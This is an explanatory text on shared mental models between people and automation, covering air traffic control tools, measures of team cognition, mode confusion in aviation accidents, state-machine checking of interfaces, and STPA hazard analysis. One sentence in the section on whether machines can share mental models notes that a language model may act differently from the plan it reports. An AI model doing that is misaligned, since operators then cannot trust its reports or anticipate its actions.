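A machine that sends no message may be working as its designers intended, but among people such silence would count as bad teamwork. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) explain why in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, drawing on the study of conversation. They use "common ground" to mean the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a joint activity share, which allow them to understand each other's signals.

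People who work together enter into what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, repair mistaken assumptions, and give notice before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may stop following the usual rules of the road and turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers.

Keeping common ground takes effort even with good equipment, because a display can give everyone the same information without showing who has taken it in. At an army exercise the researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called that person to make sure.

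When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can correct for the uneven lift until it reaches the limit of its authority, and the crew may then take over late and unprepared. This is an aviation example of the hidden compensation that Bainbridge described. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues object that such thresholds ignore context, so the alarm tends to sound too early and too often, or too late. They want machines to signal difficulty before they fail, as a good colleague would.

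Messages also take up the receiver's time and attention, so the compact requires partners to limit the effort coordination takes. *Quenching Thirst for Human Machine Teaming Guidance*, from the research organisation MITRE, lists common ground among the themes designers should address and describes good teammates as volunteering information.

### A common work space for air traffic controllers

The French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc defined two agents as cooperating when each has goals that can interfere with the other's, and each tries to manage the interference to make the other's work or their common task easier. For *Role of a Common Frame of Reference in Cognitive Cooperation*, Hoc and Carlier (2002) had two radar controllers manage heavy traffic together in one simulated sector and analysed what they said. The controllers built and updated a common frame of reference, a joint picture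 of the situation that helped them detect and resolve clashes between their plans without discussing each one.

Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine and Serge Debernard wanted machines to take part in this too, so they proposed a common work space, a display on which people and machines can all enter parts of their picture of the situation. *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems* (Debernard, Guiost and colleagues, 2009) describes a version for French air traffic control that can hold information, problems, strategies, solutions and commands. Each partner adds to the space, compares it with its own picture and tries to resolve any difference by negotiating, accepting the other's view or imposing its own.

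To find out what the space should contain, the researchers recorded six teams of three professional controllers. Controllers volunteered information in 58% of the coded exchanges and requested it in only 15%. When two controllers' pictures differed, one imposed a view in 58% of cases, one accepted the other's in 19%, and they negotiated in 23%, mainly about strategy. One team that volunteered a lot of information early had few clashes later. Another said little for the first ten minutes and then had clashes in the critical period just before a conflict. These two teams are weak evidence that it is best to build a common picture before anyone urgently needs it.

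The group then built a support tool called STAR. Controllers put the aircraft involved in a conflict into a "cluster" and enter a strategy, such as turning one aircraft behind another, and STAR calculates the trajectory. If the new trajectory would conflict with a third aircraft, STAR adds that aircraft to the cluster, which shows the controllers that their picture of the problem was incomplete. Controllers had only limited trust in an earlier tool, which followed its own strategy.

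Three pairs of professional controllers tested STAR in traffic twice as heavy as usual. In each pair, a planning controller looked ahead for problems and a tactical controller resolved them. The pairs created a cluster for 93% of conflicts. When STAR was available, they added a strategy or an instruction to 75% of the clusters and delegated 63% of these to STAR, but only 24% completely. They often wanted to send an aircraft back to its original route sooner than STAR did, because STAR kept aircraft 12 nautical miles apart instead of the standard 6.

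Workload also depended on how the work was divided between the controllers. It was not significantly higher than without STAR when the planning controller chose the strategy and the tactical controller checked STAR's solution, but it was significantly higher when the tactical controller had to do both. Controllers also found the interface awkward. All the test conditions included the common work space, so the trial could not show how much the space itself helped.

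### Observability, predictability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods named two requirements for cooperation, observability and directability. Observability means that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next in relation to the state of the process. Directability means that users can easily redirect the machine when they see a need to intervene. Klein and colleagues added that partners must be able to predict each other.

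A system can have some of these properties and lack others. A valve controller that displayed every movement but chose its movements at random would be observable but not predictable. One that followed a simple rule but had no display would not be observable, though an experienced operator could still predict what it would do. Without a manual override, neither controller would be directable.

Designers may also have to trade predictability against adaptation. Klein and colleagues warned that the more a machine adapts to its operator's working style, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt to the machine, because its behaviour keeps changing. They recommended policies, which are limits on a machine's behaviour that people can change while it is running, without rewriting its code. The tank operator could set a policy requiring the controller to get approval before raising the inflow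 above 7 litres a second. This would make the controller easier to direct and predict.

Klein and colleagues report that cockpit automation has often left pilots wondering what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A transparency display answers these questions by showing the machine's plan, reasons and forecast. For the tank, the display could show that the inflow is rising to 6 litres a second because the level dipped while customers' demand stayed at 5. It could also show that the valve will reach its limit if the loss grows by another 2 litres a second.

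The order in which people see information also matters. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants decided, with advice from a computer, whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw satellite positions, the weather and the entry angle, while others went straight to the proposed trajectory. All participants made their own decision before they saw the computer's recommendation, and could then change their decision.

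The experiment had two phases with 90 participants each. The computer's recommendations were always correct in the first phase and 60% of the time in the second. People who saw the background information made better decisions before and after the recommendation, and were better at recognising when the computer would be wrong. Showing background information works even if nobody can explain the recommender's algorithm. An explanation that comes after the recommendation, by contrast, leaves the person to reason backwards from an answer.

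### The machine's side of the model

In software, the machine's side of a shared model has up to three components. A state estimate contains the current values of the process and, ideally, their uncertainty. A task model contains the goals, the limits and rules for predicting what each action will do. The third component is an estimate of the person's beliefs, which the program infers from what they have looked at, entered or done.

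Many machines have only the state estimate and the task model. STAR had the positions and predicted paths of aircraft, and conflict-resolution methods that its designers had taken from controllers. Its only information about the controllers' beliefs was what they entered in the work space. Scheutz and colleagues proposed a framework in 2017 that would let a robot represent a human teammate's knowledge, and Gervits and colleagues implemented it in 2020. Andrews and colleagues point out that the implementation shared models only between robots, and that nobody measured what the human believed. A machine's estimate of a person's beliefs is not a shared model until someone has checked it against what the person believes.

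### Deciding whether to send a message

Suppose an intact tank has a better controller, which also reads a flow meter on the customers' pipe and a log of the pages the operator opens. The controller's designers have set a penalty of 2 for interrupting the operator and 100 for letting the tank run low.

1. **21:00.** The operator opens the inflow page, which shows 5 litres a second.
2. **21:20.** Customers increase their draw to 6, and the controller raises the inflow to match. The level stays at 2.0 m. The operator does not reopen the page, so the program estimates an 80% probability that the operator still believes the inflow is 5. The other 20% covers the chance that the operator has heard about the change, perhaps by phone.
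3. **Still 21:20.** Nothing the operator is doing depends on the inflow. The program puts the chance that the outdated belief will cause a low tank at 1%. The expected cost of silence is 0.8 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.8, which is less than 2. The program sends nothing.
4. **21:50.** The operator enters an order to supply a new customer with 2.5 litres a second from 22:00. If the inflow were still 5, the total would be 7.5, which the valve could supply. In fact it will be 8.5, and the limit is 8, so the level will fall by 1.5 cm a minute.
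5. **Still 21:50.** The order is also evidence about what the operator believes. Suppose an operator who believes the inflow is 5 would place such an order half the time, and one who knows it is 6 would do so one time in 20. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the operator's belief is out of date rises to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 98%.
6. **The message.** The chance that the outdated belief will cause a low tank is now, say, 90%. The expected cost of silence is about 88, so the program sends a message. It gives the current inflow, the total after the new order, the valve's limit and the rate at which the level will fall.

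The operator's response to the message is also part of the exchange. If the operator clicks "acknowledge", the program can infer little more than that someone clicked. If the operator cuts the order to 2 litres a second, they have probably understood the correction. The operator might also reply that another customer will stop drawing 1.5 litres a second at 22:00, which would bring the total down to 7. In that case, the machine's model needs updating.

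The arithmetic is easy, but good inputs are hard to get. A log can show that a page was open but not that anybody read it. If the chance of harm at 21:20 were 10% instead of 1%, the expected loss from silence would be 8, and the program should have sent a message immediately. A designer who underestimates rare harms will therefore build a program that stays silent too often.

### Measuring agreement

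Researchers have several ways to measure how much two partners' models agree. One method uses similarity ratings, in which participants rate how closely pairs of concepts, such as "inflow" and "leak", are related. A program such as Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network, and researchers compare the networks.

Researchers can use probes, pausing a simulation to ask participants what is happening. Probes mainly measure situation awareness, which is what a person perceives, how they understand it and what they expect to happen next. Andrews and colleagues caution that situation awareness depends on attention and working memory as well as on the longer-lasting mental model. Researchers can also ask each partner to predict what the other will do, which comes closest to the definition of a shared process model.

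A set of questions for the leaking tank, when it is losing 1 litre a second, might give these results:

| Question | Correct answer | Controller's model | Operator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the level? | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| What will the controller do if the level dips? | Open the valve | Open the valve | Open the valve |
| What is the inflow? | 6 litres a second | 6 litres a second | 5 litres a second |
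| How much more can the valve supply? | 2 litres a second | 2 litres a second | 3 litres a second |
| Is the tank leaking? | Yes | No answer | No |

The controller's model and the operator agree on two of the five questions. The model is right on four, and the operator is right on two. Researchers can measure agreement only on what they think to ask about, so if they had asked only the first two questions, they would have found perfect agreement.

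Agreement also differs from accuracy, as the psychologist Nancy Cooke and her colleagues warned in 2000: "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". They proposed further measures for teams with specialised roles, including how much each member knows about the others' jobs. For the tank operator, that knowledge would include the valve's limit.

The way researchers measure shared mental models can change what they find. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, combined 23 studies of human teams. Similarity between members' models correlated at 0.27 with team processes such as coordination and planning when researchers used similarity ratings, but at −0.05, essentially zero, when they used questionnaires and rating scales. This is probably because such scales record how much people know or agree but not how they connect ideas.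 Teams with more similar models tended to perform better whichever method researchers used.

### What agreement buys

The largest body of evidence comes from teams of people. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) combined 107 studies of 7,778 teams in *Conditioning team cognition*. After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.35 between team cognition and performance, and 80% of the true correlations probably lie between 0.16 and 0.54. If both measures were normally distributed, about 61% of teams with above-average team cognition would also perform above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

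That advantage is useful but not decisive, and shared models may not be its only cause, since success may also lead team members to agree. "Team cognition" also covers both similar knowledge and divided knowledge, where members know different things but know whom to ask.

It is not clear whether similar or divided knowledge helps teams more. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies and found that divided knowledge had the stronger relationship with performance. A 2017 update with the same title, by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, found that similar knowledge had the stronger relationship with performance, though divided knowledge was still more closely related to how teams worked together. Neither result suggests that partners should know all the same things.

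There is much less evidence on people working with machines. Andrews and colleagues concluded in 2022 that nobody had yet established a quantitative link between shared human–AI models and better team performance. In 2018, Hanna and Richards had found positive correlations, but the participants themselves rated how well they and a virtual partner understood each other.

Srivastava and colleagues measured agreement directly, by comparing participants' judgements with the computer's. But the computer was always right about whether conditions were safe for a landing, so anyone who agreed with it on that point was also right. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of agreeing with the computer from the benefit of being right.

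In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested whether people work better with an AI partner if they get to know it first. Sixty participants played a surveillance game in which they flew one aircraft and an AI agent flew another. The team had to identify targets and the targets' weapons. Identifying targets was safe, but identifying weapons meant flying within their range. The agent's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work. Twenty participants read a six-page description of the agent, 20 practised with it, and 20 got only basic instructions. All then played four four-minute rounds.

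| Group | Average score per round | Correct predictions of the agent's behaviour, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 1,275 | 1.50 |
| Read the description | 1,287 | 1.85 |
| Practised with the agent | 1,295 | 1.84 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants who had read about the agent or practised with it were more likely to send it after weapons, especially in the first two rounds, but the control group later began to do the same. Familiarity with the agent seems to have helped people find a sensible division of work sooner, but it could also make them too cautious. Many of those who read the description left all the dangerous work to the agent, which gave them steady scores but ruled out the bonus for finishing early.

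The experiment was a weak test of shared models. The prediction quiz had only three questions. If each offered two answers, as the published example did, guessing would give an average of 1.5, the same as the control group's score. The agent also followed fixed rules and did not estimate what its partner believed, so only the human side of the model could improve. Similar limits apply to much of the field. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of teams of people and autonomous systems, most of them done in laboratories.

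### Is team cognition in the models or in the interaction?

Cooke came to doubt that comparing individuals' models is the best way to study a team. In her view, team cognition lies largely in the interaction between members, so researchers should study the team as a whole. For example, a team could answer a questionnaire together, so that its usual leadership and communication habits shape the answers. She noted in 2004 that very little research had done this, and Andrews and colleagues found the same 18 years later.

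Some of the evidence supports her. Niler and colleagues found that having similar models correlated more strongly with performance in teams that worked in one place (0.35) than in dispersed teams (0.27), and in teams that worked at the same time (0.36) than in those that did not (0.22). They had predicted the opposite. If similar models help because they let people coordinate without talking, they should matter most when team members are far apart or work at different times. Perhaps similar models help mainly when people can also talk. But only three studies covered dispersed teams and six covered teams working at different times, so this evidence is thin.

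Supporters of shared models can reply that interaction helps the partners later only if it changes something in them. If a machine hands over control when there is no time to talk, the operator has to act on whatever model he or she already has. Designers can also inspect a machine's model and test an operator's before the two have worked together. For automation, the two views lead to compatible advice, which is to design the exchanges between the partners and check whether those exchanges leave each able to predict the other. Cooke's criticism applies more strongly to studies that compare models once and ignore how the partners correct them.

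### Can a machine share a mental model?

Groom and Nass's point that robots lack humanlike mental models leads to another objection, that a person cannot share such a model with a machine. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation "today or on the horizon" could fully enter into the agreements people make with each other. They thought future machines might at best be teammates as a young child or a novice can be. Charles Billings and David Woods argued that people and machines will always differ in their ability to coordinate, and that this will always cause difficulties for designers.

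To share a process model, people and machines need only make compatible predictions, and even a valve controller can predict what its valve will do. Current language models can also discuss a plan in ordinary words, which the machines of 2004 could not do. But such a system may act differently from the plan it reports, so operators need to check its predictions against its behaviour.

The objection is more convincing about the human side. People often predict what a colleague will do by imagining themselves in their place, and Klein and colleagues warned that this does not usually work with machines. In Bowers and colleagues' experiment, some participants without experience of AI wrongly assumed that all machine-learning systems keep learning while in use. But among participants who had read about the agent or practised with it, those with AI experience scored lower on the quiz than those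 without, averaging 1.45 compared with 2.11. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers suspected that the experienced participants had applied what they knew about other systems to an agent that worked differently.

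## How the person's model and the machine's state come apart

A person and a machine can start with compatible models that stop matching during use, usually because the machine has modes. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to commands and events. With Caps Lock on, the same keystrokes produce capitals, and in some airliners the same turn of a knob can set either an angle or a speed, depending on the mode. To predict what the machine will do, a person has to know which mode it is in and what that mode does, and a wrong belief about either is called mode confusion.

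Psychologists first studied mode errors in which a person takes an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. A typist who leaves caps lock on makes this kind of error, but sees the unwanted capitals at once. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that machines that change modes on their own make a second kind more likely, in which the pilot takes no wrong action but fails to notice the change and so fails to intervene. A pilot who has given no command has little reason to check the mode.

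Mode confusion often ends in an automation surprise. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes this as a machine doing something the pilots did not explicitly order, which leaves them asking what it is doing and why. Pilots can be wrong about the mode long before the surprise, which sometimes comes too late to help.

### Routes to disagreement

The machine may change mode without a command. In September 1994 an Airbus A310 was descending towards Paris Orly, and its crew had already selected the altitude for a go-around (an abandoned landing). As the flaps extended, the aircraft exceeded its speed limit by two knots for two seconds. According to *AF447 wreckage found*, a post on a pilots' forum, the speed protection then triggered a change of mode, and because the selected altitude was above the aircraft, the new mode was a climb. The nose rose to 60°, the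 speed fell to 35 knots and the aircraft stalled, according to *A310, vicinity Paris Orly France, 1994*. The crew recovered and landed safely. One of the new recommendations from the BEA, the French accident investigator, was about displaying when the speed protection activates.

A command's effect may also depend on context. On the Airbus A320, one knob set either the angle of descent or the vertical speed, and a push-button selected which. Inagaki reports that in 1992 a crew approaching Strasbourg wanted to descend at 3.3° but had left the system in vertical-speed mode, where the same setting meant 3,300 feet a minute. At 145 knots, a plausible approach speed, a 3.3° descent is about 850 feet a minute. The aircraft descended roughly four times as fast as the crew intended and hit a mountain.

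The official commission of inquiry was less certain than Inagaki about how this happened and kept several hypotheses open, including a very improbable fault in the control panel. But according to an extract published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), under every hypothesis the accident was possible only because the crew did not perceive the excessive descent rate. The commission recommended showing the target value on the pilots' primary flight display and making the control panel's own display unambiguous, according to another extract from the FAA (2022).

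Feedback may be missing or too faint, as with the leaking tank. In 1985 the rightmost engine of a Boeing 747 failed at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The autopilot lowered the left wing to counter the resulting yaw. The pilots were concentrating on the falling airspeed, and the autopilot gave them no clear sign of how much it was correcting. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled right and dived, and he regained control at 9,500 feet.

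Finally, a person's model may be incomplete from the start. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 unintentionally triggered the go-around mode during an approach. He knew the mode was active but did not follow the procedure for cancelling it, and tried to descend by pushing on the controls. The autopilot countered his push as it would a disturbance, by adjusting the stabiliser, the movable surface at the tail. The aircraft stalled and crashed. A clearer mode display would not have solved this problem, because the pilot knew which mode was active but not how it would respond to his push. In simulator studies, Sarter and Woods found that even experienced airline pilots had gaps in their knowledge of how modes behave in unusual situations.

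### The Toulouse test flight

Several of these causes combined on 30 June 1994, when an Airbus A330 crashed during a test flight at Toulouse, killing all seven people on board. The crew were testing experimental autopilot software with a simulated engine failure just after take-off. The captain, Airbus's chief test pilot, let the co-pilot fly the take-off while he engaged the autopilot, reduced the left engine to idle and switched off one of the hydraulic systems.

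*Annexe 1*, the inquiry's transcript of the cockpit voice recording, gives the times of the crew's calls. The pitch and speed figures come mainly from a bulletin Airbus sent to operators. *Flight International* reported the bulletin, and a forum thread, *Airbus crash question* (BOAC, 2009), reproduces it. The crew's beliefs in the table are inferences from the test plan, the briefing and what the pilots said.

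| Recording time (min:s) | What happened | What the crew seem to have believed | What the autopilot was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30:10 | The captain engaged the autopilot at about 150 knots | It would control speed through the engine failure | Controlling speed, with a level-off at 2,000 feet selected |
| 30:14 | The captain called the engine failure; the nose began to drop from 29° to 25° | It was lowering the nose to protect the speed, as planned | Switching to altitude capture at about this time |
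| By 30:22 | The nose was rising again; the captain said he did not know what had gone | Something was wrong, but they did not know what | Raising the nose to follow a climb calculated for two engines |
| 30:25 | The captain said "I have control"; speed was falling to about 100 knots | The autopilot was not behaving correctly | Still in altitude capture until it disconnected about a second later |
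| 30:31 | The stall warning sounded | The captain had to recover by hand | Disconnected |

In Inagaki's account, the aircraft was climbing at about 6,000 feet a minute with both engines running. At that rate it would reach 2,000 feet in 20 seconds, so the autopilot had to start preparing to level off almost immediately. It calculated its path from the two-engine climb rate, but on one engine the aircraft could climb at only about 2,000 feet a minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to achieve the calculated climb, and the aircraft lost speed. Unlike the mode the crew expected, altitude capture did not limit the pitch to protect the speed.

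Inagaki puts the highest pitch at 31.6°, while Airbus's bulletin puts it at 33°. By then the speed was about 18 knots below the minimum needed to keep the aircraft straight on one engine at full power. The aircraft rolled left to a bank of 110°. The captain got the wings level again, but the aircraft was too low to pull out of its dive.

Accounts differ on how much the crew understood. Airbus wrote that the crew recognised the change in speed and pitch immediately, and most probably let it develop so that their instruments could record it. An *Air et Cosmos* article, translated in the forum thread *A330 test flight accident in 1994* (Skye Pilot, 2001), said they let it develop for about 12 seconds. The inquiry's preliminary findings, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, list the crew's inability to identify the autopilot's mode as a contributing factor.

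The transcript fits the inquiry's account better. The captain took control only 11 seconds after the call of "engine failure", and for part of that time the nose was dropping as planned. He first expressed confusion three seconds before he took over. The crew may have noticed the pitch and speed changing without knowing why, but they cannot have knowingly watched the problem for 12 seconds.

The crew had little chance to notice the mode change. The primary flight display normally showed the mode, but the extreme pitch obscured it. The captain was also busy with the engine and the hydraulics. In the transcript of the preparations for this take-off, nobody mentions that the autopilot was still set to an altitude of 2,000 feet. An earlier take-off with the same test had gone well, but the captain was flying then instead of the co-pilot, and he raised the nose to only 14.5°, compared with more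 than 25° this time.

Mode confusion was one of many causes. The inquiry also listed the use of maximum thrust instead of the planned setting, a centre of gravity far to the rear, an imprecise briefing and the captain's slow reaction. The crew could see that they were losing speed without knowing the mode, and the test engineer warned "take care the speed" six seconds after the captain took control. The inquiry recommended looking for ways to give altitude capture the same protection as the other modes, which would make an unnoticed mode change less dangerous.

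### Comparing two state machines

At 30:22 the machine was in altitude capture, while the crew's model had it controlling speed. Michael Heymann of the Technion and Asaf Degani of NASA developed a method for finding such mismatched pairs before anyone uses the machine. As Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, explain, the analyst starts with four descriptions:

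- the machine, written as a list of states and the events that move it from one state to another;
- the task, written as classes of states that the user must be able to tell apart;
- the interface, which determines which events the user can observe;
- the user's model, written as a second, usually smaller list of states and transitions.

The analyst then runs the machine and the user's model together on the same events. Suppose the machine is in state *q* and the user's model is in state *p*, written (*q*, *p*). If an event moves the machine to *q′* and the interface shows it, the user's model should also move, and the pair becomes (*q′*, *p′*). If the interface does not show the event, only the machine moves, and the pair becomes (*q′*, *p*). An interface can also give several events the same signal. The user's model then moves, but the user cannot tell which event occurred.

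The user needs to know only the class of the machine's state, not the exact state. An error state occurs when the machine is in one class and the user's model indicates another. A blocking state occurs when the machine can trigger an event that the interface shows but the user's model does not include. If neither can ever occur, the interface and the user's model are correct for the task.

### A cruise control that drops to standby

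A cruise control for heavy traffic might work only while its sensor detects a car ahead. In its Following state, it controls the speed and keeps a gap. In Standby, the driver controls the speed. The driver presses Set to start it when a car is in view, and braking returns it to Standby. It also switches to Standby, without any signal, if the sensor stops detecting the car ahead, and the driver does not know that it can do this.

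The driver must be able to distinguish "the car controls its speed" from "I control the speed". Starting with both models in Standby, the comparison gives:

| Event | Machine | Driver's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver presses Set | Standby → Following | Standby → Following | They agree |
| Driver brakes while following | Following → Standby | Following → Standby | They agree |
| Sensor loses the car while following | Following → Standby | Stays in Following | **Error state** |
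| Driver brakes in the error state | Stays in Standby | Following → Standby | They agree again |

The driver's model and the machine's model each have two states, Following and Standby, which makes four possible pairs. The two pairs in which the models match are harmless. In the error state, the machine is in Standby while the driver believes it is following. The opposite mismatch never occurs, because only the driver can start the cruise control.

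Suppose the car ahead goes round a bend and the sensor loses it. The driver follows at 30 km/h and finds the car stopped 25 metres away. The driver has about three seconds to brake, but expects the cruise control to do it. If the road had been clear, the driver might have braked for another reason a minute later. The two models would then have agreed again, and the driver would never have learned that they had differed.

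One repair is to have the cruise control sound a chime and display "Standby" whenever it loses the car ahead. Once the driver learns what this means, the driver's model moves to Standby at the same time as the machine, so the error state disappears. If the manufacturer adds the chime but leaves it out of the manual, the result is a blocking state, because the driver hears a signal that their model doesn't include.

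The other repair is to remove the transition, so that the cruise control keeps control after losing the car ahead and slows gently to a stop unless the driver takes over. This also eliminates the error state, since the car is still controlling its speed. However, a version that held 30 km/h until it detected another car would pass the same check, even if it detected the stopped car too late to brake. The method finds disagreements only about distinctions the designer has chosen to make, so catching this danger would require another class, such as "the car can stop in time for an obstacle".

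### Model checking and the smallest user model

An engineer can check four pairs by hand, but an airliner's autopilot produces too many to check this way. The computer scientist John Rushby used model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach, to test whether the machine and the user's model always agree. If they can disagree, the program gives designers a sequence of events that leads to the disagreement.

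In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises*, Rushby (2002) described the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner and its pilots' expectations as two state machines, and used a model checker to find a sequence in which they diverged. Pilots set an altitude and expected the aircraft to level off there. But if they adjusted the vertical speed after the autopilot had begun to capture the altitude, the adjustment cancelled the capture and the aircraft could fly past the set altitude. Human factors researchers already knew about this problem, so the result showed that the method could find a real problem, but not how many unknown ones it would find.

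Heymann and Degani also wanted to generate an interface and a user's model from the machine and the task. Showing every internal state would prevent mode confusion but would give the user too much detail, so they looked for the smallest model that is still correct. In principle, a designer can merge two machine states if the user never needs to distinguish them, now or after any later sequence of events.

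They illustrated the problem with a vehicle transmission that has eight internal states grouped into low, medium and high speeds. A driver changes speed with a lever, while the transmission moves automatically between torque states within each speed. From two of the low states, pushing the lever up selects medium, but from the third it selects high. If the display shows only "low", "medium" and "high", the driver therefore can't predict what the lever will do.

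The alternative interface splits "low" into two display modes, one for each result of pushing the lever up. The two low states that lead to medium can share a display mode because the driver does not need to tell them apart.

### Where the method stops

The analyst has to know what users actually believe about the machine, but a training manual shows only what they should believe. Two pilots with the same training may remember different exceptions. The psychologist Denis Javaux proposed that people forget conditions that rarely matter and generalise from rules that look alike. Rushby used such ideas to derive plausible simplified models from the correct one. An analyst can use these models to test for likely misunderstandings, but not for every belief a user might hold.

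The analyst also has to decide which events the user can observe. The Toulouse aircraft displayed its autopilot mode, but the extreme pitch hid the display and the captain was busy. A comparison that counted the mode change as observed would have missed the mismatch. The analyst can repeat the comparison without that signal, but must first think to do so.

The number of states is another obstacle. A machine with 20 independent on–off conditions can have about a million states, and one with 40 about a trillion, before the analyst adds the user's model. Speed, pitch and height also vary continuously, so the analyst has to divide them into ranges. At Toulouse, altitude capture became dangerous when the aircraft could no longer achieve the calculated climb. A model with a single "altitude capture" state would not distinguish a climb the aircraft could achieve from one it could not. *Using Formal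 Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) describes formal verification as proving properties of an appropriately scaled model. The proof applies to the real machine only as far as the model represents the machine correctly.

Systems that learn their behaviour from data are even harder to check, because they may have no list of modes to compare with the person's model. A neural network that steers a car can respond differently to two similar road scenes even when no named setting has changed. Engineers can still define classes by what the system does, such as "will yield" and "will not yield", and test whether people predict them correctly. But they can test only a sample of situations, so they lose the main advantage of model checking, its coverage of every case in the model.

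### Mode confusion on the road

Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Levels of Automation* that mode confusion also occurs in car and truck automation. They argue that drivers experience modes and the transitions between them, not levels of automation, and can tell only a limited number of modes apart. Manufacturers should therefore not turn every technically possible level into a mode. Inagaki notes that private drivers have far less training than pilots. A design that depends on drivers remembering an exception is therefore riskier in a car than in a cockpit.

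In 2002, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Tetsuya Kunioka found that drivers using a simulated adaptive cruise control for low speeds could lose track of its mode even after practising with it. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh later measured how quickly drivers' expectations change (*Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, 2005). They had 20 students use adaptive cruise control in a fixed driving simulator. The system could not brake hard enough if the car ahead slowed sharply, so the driver had to intervene.

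In the first three of 17 trials, the students had no warning system. They then had seven trials in which an alert correctly told them to brake, followed by one in which the alert failed to sound. On average, they took 1.62 seconds to brake in the last trial without the warning system, 1.29 seconds in the last trial with a correct alert, and 2.63 seconds when the alert failed. They were about a second slower when it failed than when they had no warning system, because they had come to expect an alert in any emergency. At 30 km/h, a car travels more than 8 metres in that second.

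For half the students, the alert also failed in the next trial. Their average braking time fell from 3.25 seconds at the first failure to 1.73 seconds at the second. Before the first failure, 15 of the students' 27 recorded comments about their driving indicated that they were relying on the alerts, compared with 6 of 28 afterwards.

The correction may not have lasted. The students' ratings of their trust in the alerts recovered quickly once the alerts worked again, and Inagaki and colleagues concluded that it would be unwise to count on drivers staying vigilant after one bad experience. The experiment tested only a small group of students in a simulator, and it involved a missing alert rather than a change of mode. Even so, it suggests that drivers who discover an unexpected transition may soon go back to driving as if it did not exist. This is a reason to remove a dangerous transition rather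 than rely on drivers to remember it.

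## Hazard analysis when several controllers share one process

Comparing state machines can reveal a mismatch between the driver's and the car's models of who controls the speed, but not whether that mismatch could hurt anyone. In a hazard analysis, engineers start with the harm they want to prevent and trace it back to the actions and beliefs that could cause it, ideally before anyone builds the machine.

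### Safety as a control problem

Older methods of hazard analysis assume that accidents begin when a part fails. For example, moisture gets into a steel tank, corrosion weakens the metal, and the tank bursts under pressure. The analyst estimates how likely each failure is and looks for barriers that would break the chain of events.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson set out a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, people, software and organisations have to keep a system within safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents happen when their control is inadequate. Control can fail because a part breaks, but it can also fail when every part works as specified.

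The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft touched the ground. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors produced false signals. Engineers knew that such sensors did this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software's process model changed to "landed", so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

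An accident in Moscow in 2012 involved two controllers, the pilots and the aircraft's logic. A Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, and the logic therefore blocked the thrust reversers. The pilots correctly believed that they had landed, but they wrongly assumed that the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft forward instead, and it hit an embankment.

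A controller's process model can stop matching the process because feedback is missing, late or false. This mismatch is a common cause of accidents in Leveson's accident model. Accidents can also happen when a controller with an accurate process model chooses badly, or when a valve fails to carry out a correct command.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. A variation on the tank example illustrates it. The machine controls only the inlet valve and holds the level at 2.0 m, while a person operates a drain near the bottom. As before, customers draw 5 litres a second and the inlet can supply at most 8 litres a second. The drain passes 3 litres a second.

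1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst lists the losses that the people concerned will not accept, such as injury or flooding, and then the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard here is that the level stays above 1.0 m while the wall is cracked. Inverting it gives a safety constraint: if the wall cracks, the level must fall below 1.0 m.
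2. **Draw the control structure.** Commands go down the page and feedback goes up, so a controller's height shows its authority. The analyst works out what each controller is responsible for, what it needs to know for that, and which feedback could tell it. A brake computer that must respond to skids needs to know when the wheels are skidding, so it needs their speeds. The drawing does not assume that anyone obeys a command.
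3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for reasons why a controller might take an unsafe action, and why a safe command might have no effect. Wrong process models enter the analysis here.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action, which they illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

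| Kind | Automatic brakes | Machine on the tank's inlet |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the action | Do not brake after landing | Does not add water when the level is near its minimum |
| Giving the action | Brake during a normal take-off | Adds water while a person is draining a cracked tank |
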